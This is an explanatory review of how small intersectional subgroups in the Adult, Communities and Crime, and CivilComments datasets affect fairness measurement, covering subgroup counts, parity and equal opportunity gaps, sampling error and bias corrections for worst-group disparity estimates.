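# Small intersectional subgroups in the Adult, Communities and Crime, and CivilComments datasets, and their effect on fairness evaluation

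## The three datasets and how subgroup fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether a machine learning model treats groups of people alike. The model is usually a classifier, a program that predicts a yes-or-no label for a record, such as a person's answers to a survey. To test a classifier, a researcher runs it on a dataset with true labels, sorts the records by sex, race or another characteristic, and compares the results across groups. Sorting by several characteristics at once gives much narrower groups, called intersectional subgroups, such as married Black women under 40. Some of these subgroups contain so few records that a handful of predictions can determine whether the model looks fair.

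Most of this testing uses a small number of public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 226 datasets, over 100 of which appeared only once. Adult, a table of census survey answers, appeared in 118 articles, more than any other dataset, and Communities and Crime came fourth with 26. CivilComments, a newer collection of online comments, has a similar standing among researchers who study text classifiers. All three are still in use. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a new training method on each of them.

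### The datasets

Adult has 48,842 rows, each for one person who answered a US census survey in 1994. Barry Becker extracted the data, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996. The 14 features include age, education, occupation, marital status, race and sex, and the task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Becker kept only records with a survey weight above 1 for people who were over 16, reported more than $100 of income and worked at least some hours a week.

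For 25 years, the documentation gave the source only as the ambiguous "1994 Census database". Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, matched the columns one by one against census files and traced them to the annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Their rebuilt version has 49,531 rows and, unlike the original, gives actual incomes in dollars. In 1994, $50,000 was a high threshold, at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicted every woman earned $50,000 or less would therefore be right about most of them. An ordinary logistic regression is indeed more accurate on the disadvantaged groups, at 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, compared with 85% overall. The high threshold also makes small subgroups harder to evaluate, because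 some fairness measures use only the people who actually earn over $50,000, and a small group of women may include hardly any.

The Adult dataset also differs slightly between papers. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites a version with 45,222 people. Fabris and colleagues report that about 7% of rows have missing values, and dropping those rows leaves about that many people. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) kept only 2,021 rows to get roughly equal numbers of people above and below the income line, which left fewer people in any subgroup.

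Each of the 1,994 rows in Communities and Crime represents a whole US community. Michael Redmond and Alok Baveja introduced the data in 2002, in a paper on a tool for sharing information among police departments. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), the data combine the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995. The 122 predictive features include median family income, the share of children with two parents at home and the share of residents who speak English poorly. The rows are not a random sample of US communities, because the compilers omitted some cities, many of them in the Midwest, where disputes over how to count rapes made the crime figures unusable. The police survey covered departments with at least 100 officers plus a random sample of smaller ones, so most police features are missing for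 1,675 of the 1,994 communities.

The target in Communities and Crime is the number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents. Fairness researchers turn this number into a binary label by choosing a threshold and calling every community above it "high crime". In the version Kearns and colleagues used for their empirical study, always guessing the more common label gives an error rate of 30%, so about three in ten communities have the less common label.

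Communities and Crime records race as percentages of each community's residents. To form subgroups, a researcher has to split each percentage into high and low. One subgroup might then be communities with many Black residents and few recent immigrants. A Black family in a mostly white town belongs to a community labelled "low" for Black residents. So when a model predicts high crime too often for a subgroup, the finding is about a set of places, and it is little evidence of how the model would treat any particular kind of person.

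The CivilComments data comes from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When the plugin shut down in 2017, its owners released the public comments that readers had posted on about 50 English-language sites since 2015. The archive has no user ids, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then paid crowd workers to label the comments (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). Each row is one comment, and the task is to predict whether it is toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. About 8% of the 1.8 million comments are toxic.

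For 450,000 of the comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", choosing from fixed lists of genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities. Jigsaw used earlier models to pick some of these comments so that raters would often see mentions of identity. Such mentions are therefore more common in the identity-labelled comments than in the full archive.

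The subgroups in CivilComments are thus sets of comments *about* people, and the data do not include the writers' demographics. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) mistakenly describes the labels as the demographic categories of the commenters. A toxic comment that mentions a group is also not necessarily aimed at it. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses the comments as a test case, points out that the toxicity and identity labels together mean only that the comment is toxic and refers to the identity.

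A comment can also mention several identities, so groups overlap in ways that they do not in Adult, which records one sex and one race for each person. Three papers handle this overlap differently, so their CivilComments results are for quite different groups. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes a version of CivilComments, gives every comment eight yes-or-no flags (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, white) and lets the groups overlap. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions. Kim and colleagues sort a much smaller selection of 3,365 comments by sex, race and religion, with "other" as one of the values for each.

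### Groups, gaps and splits

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that researchers use to compare a model's behaviour across groups. A marginal group is all records with the same value on one protected attribute, such as all women or all Black people. An intersectional subgroup is all records that share a value on each of several protected attributes. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, express it as the intersection of marginal groups, so "Black women" is the set of records in both "Black people" and "women".

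Two measures do most of the work. Let p be the share of all records for which the model predicts "yes", and p(s) the same share within group s. Then

parity gap of s = | p(s) − p |

The true labels play no part in this. If the gap is zero for every group, the model satisfies demographic parity, also known as statistical parity. The other measure looks only at records whose true label is "yes". Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those records that the model gets right, and TPR(s) the same share within group s. Then

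equal opportunity gap of s = | TPR(s) − TPR |

Ding and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both use "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates, as above. But Kearns and colleagues use the term for equal *false* positive rates, which are measured on records whose true label is "no".

Some authors compare a group with the whole dataset, and others compare it with everyone outside the group. Borkan and colleagues do the latter and call the rest of the data the "background". For parity, the gap from the whole dataset equals the gap from everyone outside the group multiplied by one minus the group's share of the data. The choice hardly matters for a subgroup that makes up 2% of the records, but for women in a dataset that is half female, the gap from the whole dataset is half the gap from men.

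For example, suppose a classifier screens 1,000 people and gives 400 of them a "yes", so p = 0.40. One subgroup has 50 people, of whom 12 get a "yes", so p(s) = 0.24 and the parity gap is 0.16. Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 deserve a "yes" and 240 of them get one, for a true positive rate of 0.80. In the subgroup, 10 people deserve a "yes" and 6 of them get one, for a rate of 0.60 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.20. If just one more of those 10 had received a "yes", the equal opportunity gap would have dropped to about 0.10, while the parity gap would have dropped only to 0.14. The equal opportunity gap is more fragile because it depends on 10 people in the subgroup, while the parity gap depends on all 50. Ding and colleagues had this problem with whole marginal groups in their rebuilt Adult data. When they raised the income threshold, so few people remained above it that the uncertainty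 around the equal opportunity results made it hard to compare methods.

The appropriate measure depends on the data. In Adult, a "yes" is a prediction of high income, which men and women should arguably receive equally often. In CivilComments, a "yes" means "toxic", and the groups differ in how often their comments are toxic. Borkan and colleagues' counts show that 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, against 8% of all comments, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have a parity gap of 20 percentage points. Measures that use the true label avoid this problem, so *WILDS* scores a model by its lowest true positive or true negative rate over the eight identities.

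Fairness measurements also depend on which records are used. Researchers normally divide a dataset at random into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing its settings, and a test set held back for the final score. Kim and colleagues use a 60/20/20 percent split for Adult and CivilComments. For Communities and Crime they use 50/10/40, because they worried that a smaller test set would contain too few records from the sparsest subgroups. Even this larger test set has only about 800 of the 1,994 communities. *WILDS* instead splits CivilComments by news article, so that comments on one article never appear in both training and test data.

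In their empirical study, Kearns and colleagues report every result on the training data, with no held-out test set. They state that they treat each dataset as if it were the entire population, which makes a subgroup's gap exact, however small the subgroup. A held-out test set is a sample, so a gap measured on it is an estimate of how the model would perform on people, places or comments that nobody has collected yet. Nearly all of the difficulty with small subgroups comes from having to estimate the gap, and that estimate is what matters to anyone who wants to deploy a model.

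### Why researchers look at intersections

If small subgroups are so troublesome, one might prefer to check the marginal groups and stop there. The trouble is that a model can pass every marginal check and still fail one combination of people completely. Take 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and sex, and a classifier that passes only Black men and white women:

| Passed | Men | Women | Total |
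|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A classifier can pass 50% of men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, yet fail every Black woman and every white man. All four marginal parity gaps are then zero, but the gap in each of the four race-by-gender subgroups is 0.50. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) introduced this example and named the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. The pattern can arise unintentionally, because a training method that penalises only marginal gaps does not penalise it.

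The example is artificial, and real cases are less stark. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors on women than on men, and the most on darker-skinned women, with an error rate of around 30%. Checking by sex alone would have shown the gap between men and women but understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

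Kearns and colleagues did their empirical study partly to find out whether gerrymandering arises by itself on ordinary data. They trained classifiers on four datasets, including Adult and Communities and Crime, with a constraint that equalised false positive rates across marginal groups only. They then ran an auditing program that searched for the worst-treated subgroup, and it often found substantial violations. This is decent evidence that marginal constraints do not protect subgroups on their own. It is weaker evidence about any particular subgroup, because the auditor searched the training data for any group that a weighted sum of the protected attributes can pick out, a family much larger than plain intersections. A search that large will find some group that fared badly by chance.

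Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong, so requiring fairness towards every conceivable group would rule out every imperfect model. In the first of the two papers, Kearns and colleagues call this "overfitting" a fairness constraint and address it by fixing in advance which attributes may define a group.

That helps, but each added binary attribute still doubles the number of subgroups, so q attributes give 2^q subgroups, and the average subgroup halves in size each time. For Adult, Kim and colleagues use four binary attributes (sex, race, age and marital status), which give 16 subgroups. For CivilComments, they use three values for sex, four for race and two for religion, which give 24. For Communities and Crime, they follow earlier work and use 18 binary attributes covering racial composition, income by race, language and immigration.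 These give 262,144 possible subgroups for 1,994 communities, so more than 99% of the subgroups must be empty.

A researcher who checks only marginal groups may therefore miss the Black women in the table, while one who checks every cell will be reading scores based on only a few records each. If half of all applicants pass, chance can't plausibly explain why all 100 people in the table's cell failed. But if the cell held only three people, all three would fail by chance one time in eight. The gap would be 0.50 in both cases. When is a subgroup's score evidence about the model, rather than mostly a result of which few records happened to be in the data?

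## How many records each subgroup contains

Kim and colleagues counted the records in each subgroup for all three datasets. They call a subgroup sparse if it holds 1% of the records or less. The last two columns of the table, calculated by dividing their counts, show the largest size that still counts as sparse and the average size of the subgroups that contain any records.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Possible subgroups | Subgroups that occur | Sparse subgroups | Sparse means at most | Average size |
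|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 4, with two values each | 16 | 16 | 2 | 488 | 3,053 |
| CivilComments (a selection) | 3,365 | 3, with two to four values each | 24 | 24 | 3 | 33 | 140 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18, with two values each | 262,144 | 1,180 | 1,175 | 19 | 1.7 |

A percentage limit is a poor guide to how reliable a score is. Under the 1% limit, an Adult subgroup of 400 people is sparse and a Communities and Crime subgroup of 25 communities is not, although a rate computed from 400 people is much steadier. At most 99 subgroups can each hold more than 1% of the data, however large the dataset is. Seven binary attributes already give 128 subgroups, so some must be sparse or empty. Any dataset with 1,180 occupied subgroups has at least 1,081 sparse ones. For Communities and Crime, the average of 1.7 communities per subgroup is therefore more informative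 than the count of 1,175 sparse subgroups.

### Adult

Adult has the largest subgroups of the three datasets. The five smallest of its 16 subgroups have 192, 233, 500, 789 and 964 people. Only the two smallest count as sparse, though the subgroup of 500 is just 12 people above the limit. Together the five hold 5.5% of the data, while the other 11 average about 4,200 people each. Kim and colleagues number the subgroups by size but do not describe them, so a reader can't tell which demographic group the 192 people belong to.

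These counts are for the whole dataset, but fairness scores normally come from the test set. With a 20% test set, the smallest subgroup contributes about 38 people. If a quarter of them earn over $50,000, as in Adult as a whole, the subgroup's equal opportunity gap depends on nine or ten people.

Common characteristics can combine to produce a subgroup this small. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy et al., 2021) reports that women make up 33% of Adult. Among the 45,222 people with no missing values, 14% are non-white and 22% are either under 25 or over 60. If the three characteristics were unrelated, about 470 people, or 1% of the data, would be non-white women under 25 or over 60. The characteristics are related, so the true number will differ, but the estimate shows how three ordinary splits can leave few records in a subgroup even when the dataset is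 large.

Finer categories use it up faster. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each Adult subgroup as they added attributes one at a time:

| Attributes | Median subgroup | Smallest subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

With only two genders, the median is also the average, so these counts cover 29,438 people, about 60% of the full dataset. The smallest subgroup there would have perhaps eight people instead of five.

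Race accounts for most of the drop in subgroup size in this table. Adult has 41 countries of origin, and a minimum of 963 records is only possible if Foulds and colleagues merged them, most likely into "US" and "foreign". Adding Adult's five race categories gives 20 subgroups instead of four, which cuts the average size by a factor of five, to about 1,470. The median falls by a factor of 30 because most of the people are in a few large subgroups of white US natives. The average therefore makes the typical subgroup look much larger than it is.

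Kim and colleagues use one more attribute than this, yet their smallest subgroup is nearly 40 times as large, probably mostly because they give race only two values. A common two-value coding keeps "white" and merges Adult's other four categories (Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and other) into a "non-white" group, which has 6,319 people in the count by Le Quy and colleagues. The five people in the smallest subgroup are still in the data after merging. If they are non-white women, for example, the score for all non-white women will hardly change even if the model gets all five wrong.

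Age coding can have the same effect. Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier work in using one group for ages 25 to 60 and another for everyone else. The second group has 10,156 people and combines 17-year-olds with 90-year-olds. If a model overpredicted income for the old and underpredicted it for the young, the errors would partly cancel.

*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) divides Adult into 30 combinations of attributes, which would average about 1,630 people each. It then counts every possible union of those combinations as a group, which gives 2^30 − 1 groups, or just over a billion. Most of these groups are large, because a typical union contains about half of the 30 combinations. Groups become small when each new attribute divides the existing ones, not simply because there are many of them.

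Some researchers also shrink the dataset before they form subgroups. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) uses seven protected attributes, covering age, sex and several races, on only 2,020 people from Adult. Kearns and colleagues kept 2,021 rows, about 4% of the original, and at that rate a subgroup of 192 people would shrink to about eight.

Balancing the labels also removes a larger share of low earners, because they are the majority. It keeps about one high earner in 12 but only one low earner in 36, so a subgroup of 192 high earners would keep about 16 people and a subgroup of 192 low earners about five. Poorer subgroups therefore shrink the most, and these are often the ones fairness researchers want to study.

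### Communities and Crime

The 18 attributes in Communities and Crime are of three kinds. Four give the shares of residents who are white, Black, Asian and Hispanic. Six give income per head for white, Black, Native American, Asian, Hispanic and other residents. Eight concern language and immigration. All 18 are numeric, so each needs its own cut-off.

Kim and colleagues do not report their cut-offs, which affect subgroup sizes because many attributes are heavily skewed. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's version of the data, where every attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the share of Black residents has a median of 0.06 and a mean of 0.18. Splitting at the median divides the communities about evenly, while splitting at the mean puts far fewer in the "high" group.

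Using one cut-off for every attribute does not avoid this choice, because each attribute is rescaled separately. A value of 0.5 represents a different amount of money in the white income attribute than in the Black income attribute.

Sparsity also affects the income attributes in Communities and Crime. The most common value for Native American per capita income is 0, probably because many communities had few or no Native American residents in 1990. In communities with only a few such residents, whether the value is "high" or "low" depends on what those few people earned.

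Many of the immigration attributes measure nearly the same thing. One is the share of residents who are foreign-born. Four are the shares of *immigrants* who arrived within the last 3, 5, 8 and 10 years, so each includes everyone in the one before. Two more are the shares of *all residents* who immigrated within the last 3 and 5 years. These two are redundant in the unscaled data, because each equals the foreign-born share multiplied by the share of immigrants who arrived in the same period.

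An exact duplicate of an attribute would double the number of possible subgroups without dividing any existing one, because no community could be high on one copy and low on the other. A near-duplicate divides existing subgroups because a few communities close to a cut-off fall on different sides of the two cut-offs, though most fall on the same side of both. The communities in a subgroup formed this way may have little in common except being close to a cut-off. Some of the 1,175 sparse subgroups therefore probably do not correspond to any kind of place that a policymaker would recognise.

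Correlations between attributes also reduce the number of subgroups, because similar communities tend to be high or low on the same attributes. The 1,994 communities fall into 1,180 subgroups. If the 18 attributes were unrelated and each split the communities in half, there would be about 1,986 subgroups, nearly all with a single member.

Even so, many subgroups contain only one community. The five subgroups that are not sparse have at least 20 communities each, which leaves at most 1,894 communities for the other 1,175 subgroups. At least 456 of those subgroups must therefore contain exactly one community. A model makes only one prediction for such a subgroup, so the subgroup's rate of positive predictions is either 0 or 1. For any model that predicts high crime for 30% of all communities, the subgroup's parity gap is therefore at least 0.30: it is 0.30 if the prediction is negative and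 0.70 if it is positive.

Splitting the data makes this worse. The 40% test set that Kim and colleagues use has about 798 communities. Even if each came from a different subgroup, 382 of the 1,180 subgroups would have no test member. A random split will not spread the communities that evenly, and on average leaves at least 530 subgroups without a test member. The 20% test set they use for the other datasets would have left at least 781 without one. Their 10% validation set has about 199 communities, so it contains no community from at least 981 subgroups.

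Subgroups with no records in the test set have no test score. When a researcher reports the worst subgroup gap on the test set, it is the worst only among the subgroups that happened to be drawn, and another random split would draw different ones.

The number of attributes is also a choice. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* uses four race attributes from Communities and Crime, and *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* uses 12. If each attribute took two values, four would give 16 subgroups with an average of 125 communities each, and 12 would give 4,096 subgroups, about twice the number of communities. The claim that Communities and Crime has extremely sparse subgroups is based on an 18-attribute definition, and the same communities form larger subgroups when fewer attributes are used.

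### CivilComments

The size of CivilComments depends on the version. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) puts the public release at 1.8 million comments in its text and at 1,999,516 in a table, probably because only the larger count includes comments set aside for testing. Only the 450,000 comments with identity labels, about a quarter of the release, can be sorted into groups. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) puts the *WILDS* version at 448,000 comments, almost exactly the number with identity labels.

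Small groups need not be a problem in CivilComments, because one percent of its 448,000 comments is 4,480, nearly ten times the limit for a sparse subgroup in Adult. The eight groups in *WILDS* are also marginal groups, such as all comments that mention women or all that mention Muslims, which are larger than their intersections.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses this arrangement. It divides each of the eight groups into toxic and non-toxic comments and scores a model by its lowest accuracy over the resulting 16 slices. Because the groups overlap, the slice sizes add up to more than the number of comments that mention any identity. Unlike the subgroup sizes in Adult, they can't be read as shares of the data.

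Intersecting eight yes-or-no identity flags would give 256 combinations, or 512 when each is divided by toxicity. These would still average 875 comments each, but many would be nearly empty, because few comments mention, say, Muslims, Black people and LGBTQ people but no other group. For efficiency, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) instead trains on just four groups, formed by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people. All four should be large, but training uses no information about the other identities.

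When *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* compares genders, it leaves out every comment that mentions more than one gender, and it does the same for ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. This stops a comment from counting twice, but it makes the groups smaller and excludes comments that discuss men and women together.

In CivilComments, even the size of a single identity group depends partly on a chosen cut-off. A comment's identity label is the fraction of raters who said the comment mentions that identity, and researchers must decide what fraction is enough to include the comment in the group. A lower cut-off enlarges every group by adding comments on which the raters disagreed.

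Kim and colleagues use 3,365 comments, less than 1% of the *WILDS* version, and do not explain why they use so few. All 24 of their subgroups appear, with an average of 140 comments each, but the three sparse ones have at most 33 each. A 20% test set would contain about seven comments from a subgroup of 33. If 8% of comments are toxic, as in the full release, the whole subgroup has two or three toxic comments, and the test set will often have none, which leaves the subgroup's true positive rate undefined.

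The paper gives no way to tell how the 3,365 comments were selected. If they are a random sample of the identity-labelled comments, the three subgroups are sparse only because of the sampling, and each could have up to several thousand comments in the full data. But the selection may have kept only comments with identity labels for sex, race and religion all at once. Such comments could well be scarce, in which case going back to the full data would not help much. The paper's count of three sparse subgroups therefore describes only its own selection, not CivilComments as a whole.

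### Why small subgroups are small

Some subgroups are small because few such people exist. The smallest subgroup in the count by Foulds and colleagues has 5 people out of 29,438. A survey that sampled people in the same way would need about 590,000 respondents to find 100 from that subgroup. Doubling or tripling the dataset would yield only about 10 or 15, so a researcher who wants a usable number would have to look for members of the subgroup specifically.

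Other subgroups are small because the people who built the dataset did not collect or label more records, as is clear with Adult. Le Quy and colleagues also describe KDD Census-Income, which draws on the same census survey for 1994 and 1995 and has a similar prediction task. It has 299,285 rows, and after cleaning it includes 148,109 women, compared with 16,192 in Adult. Some of the difference is less useful than it looks, since KDD Census-Income covers all ages and many of its rows are for children. Still, it is evidence that the Census Bureau had interviewed many more people than Adult includes.

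The other two datasets also have gaps of this kind. Communities and Crime omits cities with disputed crime figures and every community that was missing from either the census or the crime data. In CivilComments, three quarters of the released comments have no identity labels. Many of these comments surely mention women or Muslims, but nobody can count those that do without further labelling.

Finally, researchers make subgroups small through their own choices, such as using eight overlapping measures of language and immigration, keeping only 4% of Adult to balance the labels, or testing on 3,365 comments when 448,000 are available. These choices are easy to reverse, unlike a shortage of people or labels, so they are the first thing to check when a paper reports sparse subgroups.

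A single subgroup can be small for all of these reasons. Suppose a study balances Adult's labels and has no foreign-born Native American women in its test set. Few lived in the country, the survey included fewer, and the balancing step probably removed the rest. Readers can't tell from the count of zero which step was responsible, so they need documentation of each one.

### What a count leaves out

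A large subgroup can still contain few of the records that a particular fairness measure uses. In KDD Census-Income, the equal opportunity gap is calculated only from people with a high income, who make up just 3,711 (2.5%) of the 148,109 women. Dividing these women further by race or age leaves even fewer in each subgroup. Kim and colleagues and Foulds and colleagues report subgroup totals for Adult and Communities and Crime without a breakdown by label, which makes equal opportunity look easier to measure than it is.

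In Communities and Crime, the number of positive labels depends on the threshold a paper chooses. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* labels a community "high crime" if its rate is above the 70th percentile, which gives about 600 positive communities. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* describes its label as covering the 70% of communities with the highest rates, which would give about 1,400. With the same communities and subgroups, the second definition leaves more than twice as many records for computing the equal opportunity gap.

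A count can also overstate how much evidence a subgroup provides, because similar records add less information. Two hundred comments posted under the same three news articles tend to share a topic and vocabulary, so a model that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify many of the others. They provide less evidence than 200 comments from 200 articles. Neighbouring towns with similar histories pose the same problem in Communities and Crime.

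A model may treat the 192 people in Adult's smallest subgroup well or very badly, and the count doesn't show which. The number of people needed to detect a gap depends on its size. The 38 people from this subgroup in the test set are plenty for detecting a gap of 0.50, but nearly useless for detecting one of 0.05.

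## What statistical theory says about small-group estimates

The size of gap that an evaluation can detect in a small group depends on sampling error, the difference between a rate computed from a sample and the true rate in the population. A short calculation gives the typical size of this error.

### The error in a single rate

Suppose a model would give a positive prediction to a share p of everyone in a subgroup, and the test set contains n independently drawn members of it. Score each person 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one, so that the average score is p. The variance of one score, its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard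 error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Unless the sample is very small, a subgroup's measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true rate in about 95% of samples. A 20% test set from Adult contains 38 people from the smallest subgroup. If their true rate is 0.20, the standard error is 0.065 and the 95% margin is about ±0.13. Even if the true rate is the same for everyone else, the measured parity gap will exceed 0.10 in about one test set in ten.

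Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many people in the subgroup. Adding people outside the subgroup barely helps. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of a parity gap as the sum of two terms of the form p(1 − p)/n, one for the subgroup and one for everyone else. In Adult's test set, more than 9,700 people are outside the subgroup, and their term is less than 1% of the subgroup's.

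For equal opportunity, n includes only the people whose true label is positive, so the margins are wider. The table applies the formula to several Adult subgroups, assuming that 25% of each subgroup earns over $50,000 and that the model predicts a high income for 20% of the whole subgroup and 60% of its high earners.

| People in the dataset | In a 20% test set | Margin for the positive prediction rate | High earners in the test set | Margin for the true positive rate |
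|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 (smallest) | 38 | ±0.13 | 10 | ±0.30 |
| 500 | 100 | ±0.08 | 25 | ±0.19 |
| 964 | 193 | ±0.06 | 48 | ±0.14 |
| 3,053 (average) | 611 | ±0.03 | 153 | ±0.08 |

Narrowing the last margin to ±0.05 would take about 370 high earners in the test set. A subgroup would need about 7,400 people in the full dataset to supply that many, more than twice the average for Adult subgroups. Poorer subgroups would need more. Ferrara and colleagues likewise got wider intervals for equal opportunity than for parity when they audited Adult by race, age and sex.

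The true p in the formula is unknown, so researchers usually substitute the measured rate. If the model gives everyone in the group the same prediction, the measured rate is 0 or 1 and the estimated error is zero. This problem matters most in tiny groups. One Adult test set used by Ferrara and colleagues had two girls under 18 in the race category "Other". The standard interval for their parity gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is implausibly narrow for two people. Resampling the data gave the same interval because the two predictions were identical, so every resample was the same. A more believable Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488.

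*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the same failure in tests of language models with only 20 questions, where some standard intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. The Wilson interval is one simple alternative, and *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) includes it in its software for comparing subgroups. The interval contains every possible true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p. If a model gives no positive predictions in a group, the Wilson interval for the group's positive prediction rate runs from 0 to 0.66 for a group of two and from 0 to 0.09 for a group of 38.

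Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, uses a more cautious method, Bernstein's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error at any sample size, provided the variance is known. His example is a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. He calculates that a researcher would need 11,903 sentences to show at 95% confidence that the difference is real, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose.

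That number is probably much too high, because it assumes the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the program got every sentence wrong. With an error rate of 20%, the same inequality requires about 2,500 sentences, and the ordinary standard error gives about 1,000. His intervals are also wider than they need to be. They contained the true gap in every trial, even with samples of 100, although a 95% interval should miss it about one time in 20. But his more general warning, that a measured gap of zero in a small sample is weak evidence that the true gap is zero, holds under any of these methods.

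### Why the largest gap overstates the truth

A small group's measured rate is as likely to be too high as too low, unless a researcher measures many groups and reports the worst one.

A model might have a true accuracy of 0.80 in each of 24 groups of 30 records. These numbers are close to those for CivilComments in the study by Kim and colleagues, where 24 subgroups share a test set of about 670 comments. Each group's measured accuracy would have a standard error of 0.073. Under the binomial distribution, the highest measured accuracy among the 24 groups would average about 0.93 and the lowest about 0.65. The expected gap is therefore 0.28, although the true gap is zero. With 120 records per group, it would still be about 0.14.

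Averaging over all the groups does not remove the problem if the measure ignores the direction of each difference. In this example, the groups' accuracies differ from 0.80 by about 0.06 on average, although the differences would cancel if they kept their signs.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise how much a model's performance varies across groups:

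- the difference between the best and worst group
- the ratio of the best to the worst
- the largest distance of any group from the average
- the average distance from the average
- the variance across groups
- the generalised entropy index, an inequality measure from economics

All six are biased upwards, meaning that they come out too high on average. For the two distance measures, the proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. For the variance, there is an exact expression:

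expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

In the example with 24 groups, the true variance is zero and the second term is 0.16/30, or 0.0053. Noise alone would therefore give the group estimates a standard deviation of 0.073.

Lum and colleagues used simulation for the other measures. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between five and 150 groups, set each group's true performance, and averaged the results of 1,000 simulated datasets. Every measure was too high, and the excess grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. This can mislead a researcher who is comparing disparities across attributes. If a model's performance varies equally across 15 age groups and 40 languages, and each attribute divides the people evenly, it will appear to vary more across languages.

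Given this expression for the variance, one remedy is to subtract an estimate of the average squared standard error. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for combining the results of different experiments. Lum and colleagues replace any negative result with zero, since a variance can't be negative. In their simulations, the corrected estimates centred on the true value.

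A researcher also needs an interval around the estimate, and here the obvious method fails. The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing records, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But a group's measured rate already contains sampling error, and resampling adds a second round of it. If the true rate is μ, the variance of a resampled rate is

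2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is nearly twice the original μ(1 − μ)/n, so subtracting the usual correction from each resampled variance removes only about half of the noise. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues instead subtracts the average of the full expression, with each group's resampled rate in place of μ.

They tested it on 5,000 simulated records in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 records each or between 10 and 90, and true performance was either 0.8 in every group or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often, over 1,000 runs, a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

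| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated all 100 groups identically, the uncorrected interval wrongly excluded a variance of zero every time.

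Lum and colleagues then trained an ensemble of decision trees on 70% of Adult and tested it on the rest, where it was 87.3% accurate. They compared five racial groups, eight ten-year age bands and the 40 combinations of the two. For the true positive rate, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, so a researcher using them would have reported significant disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

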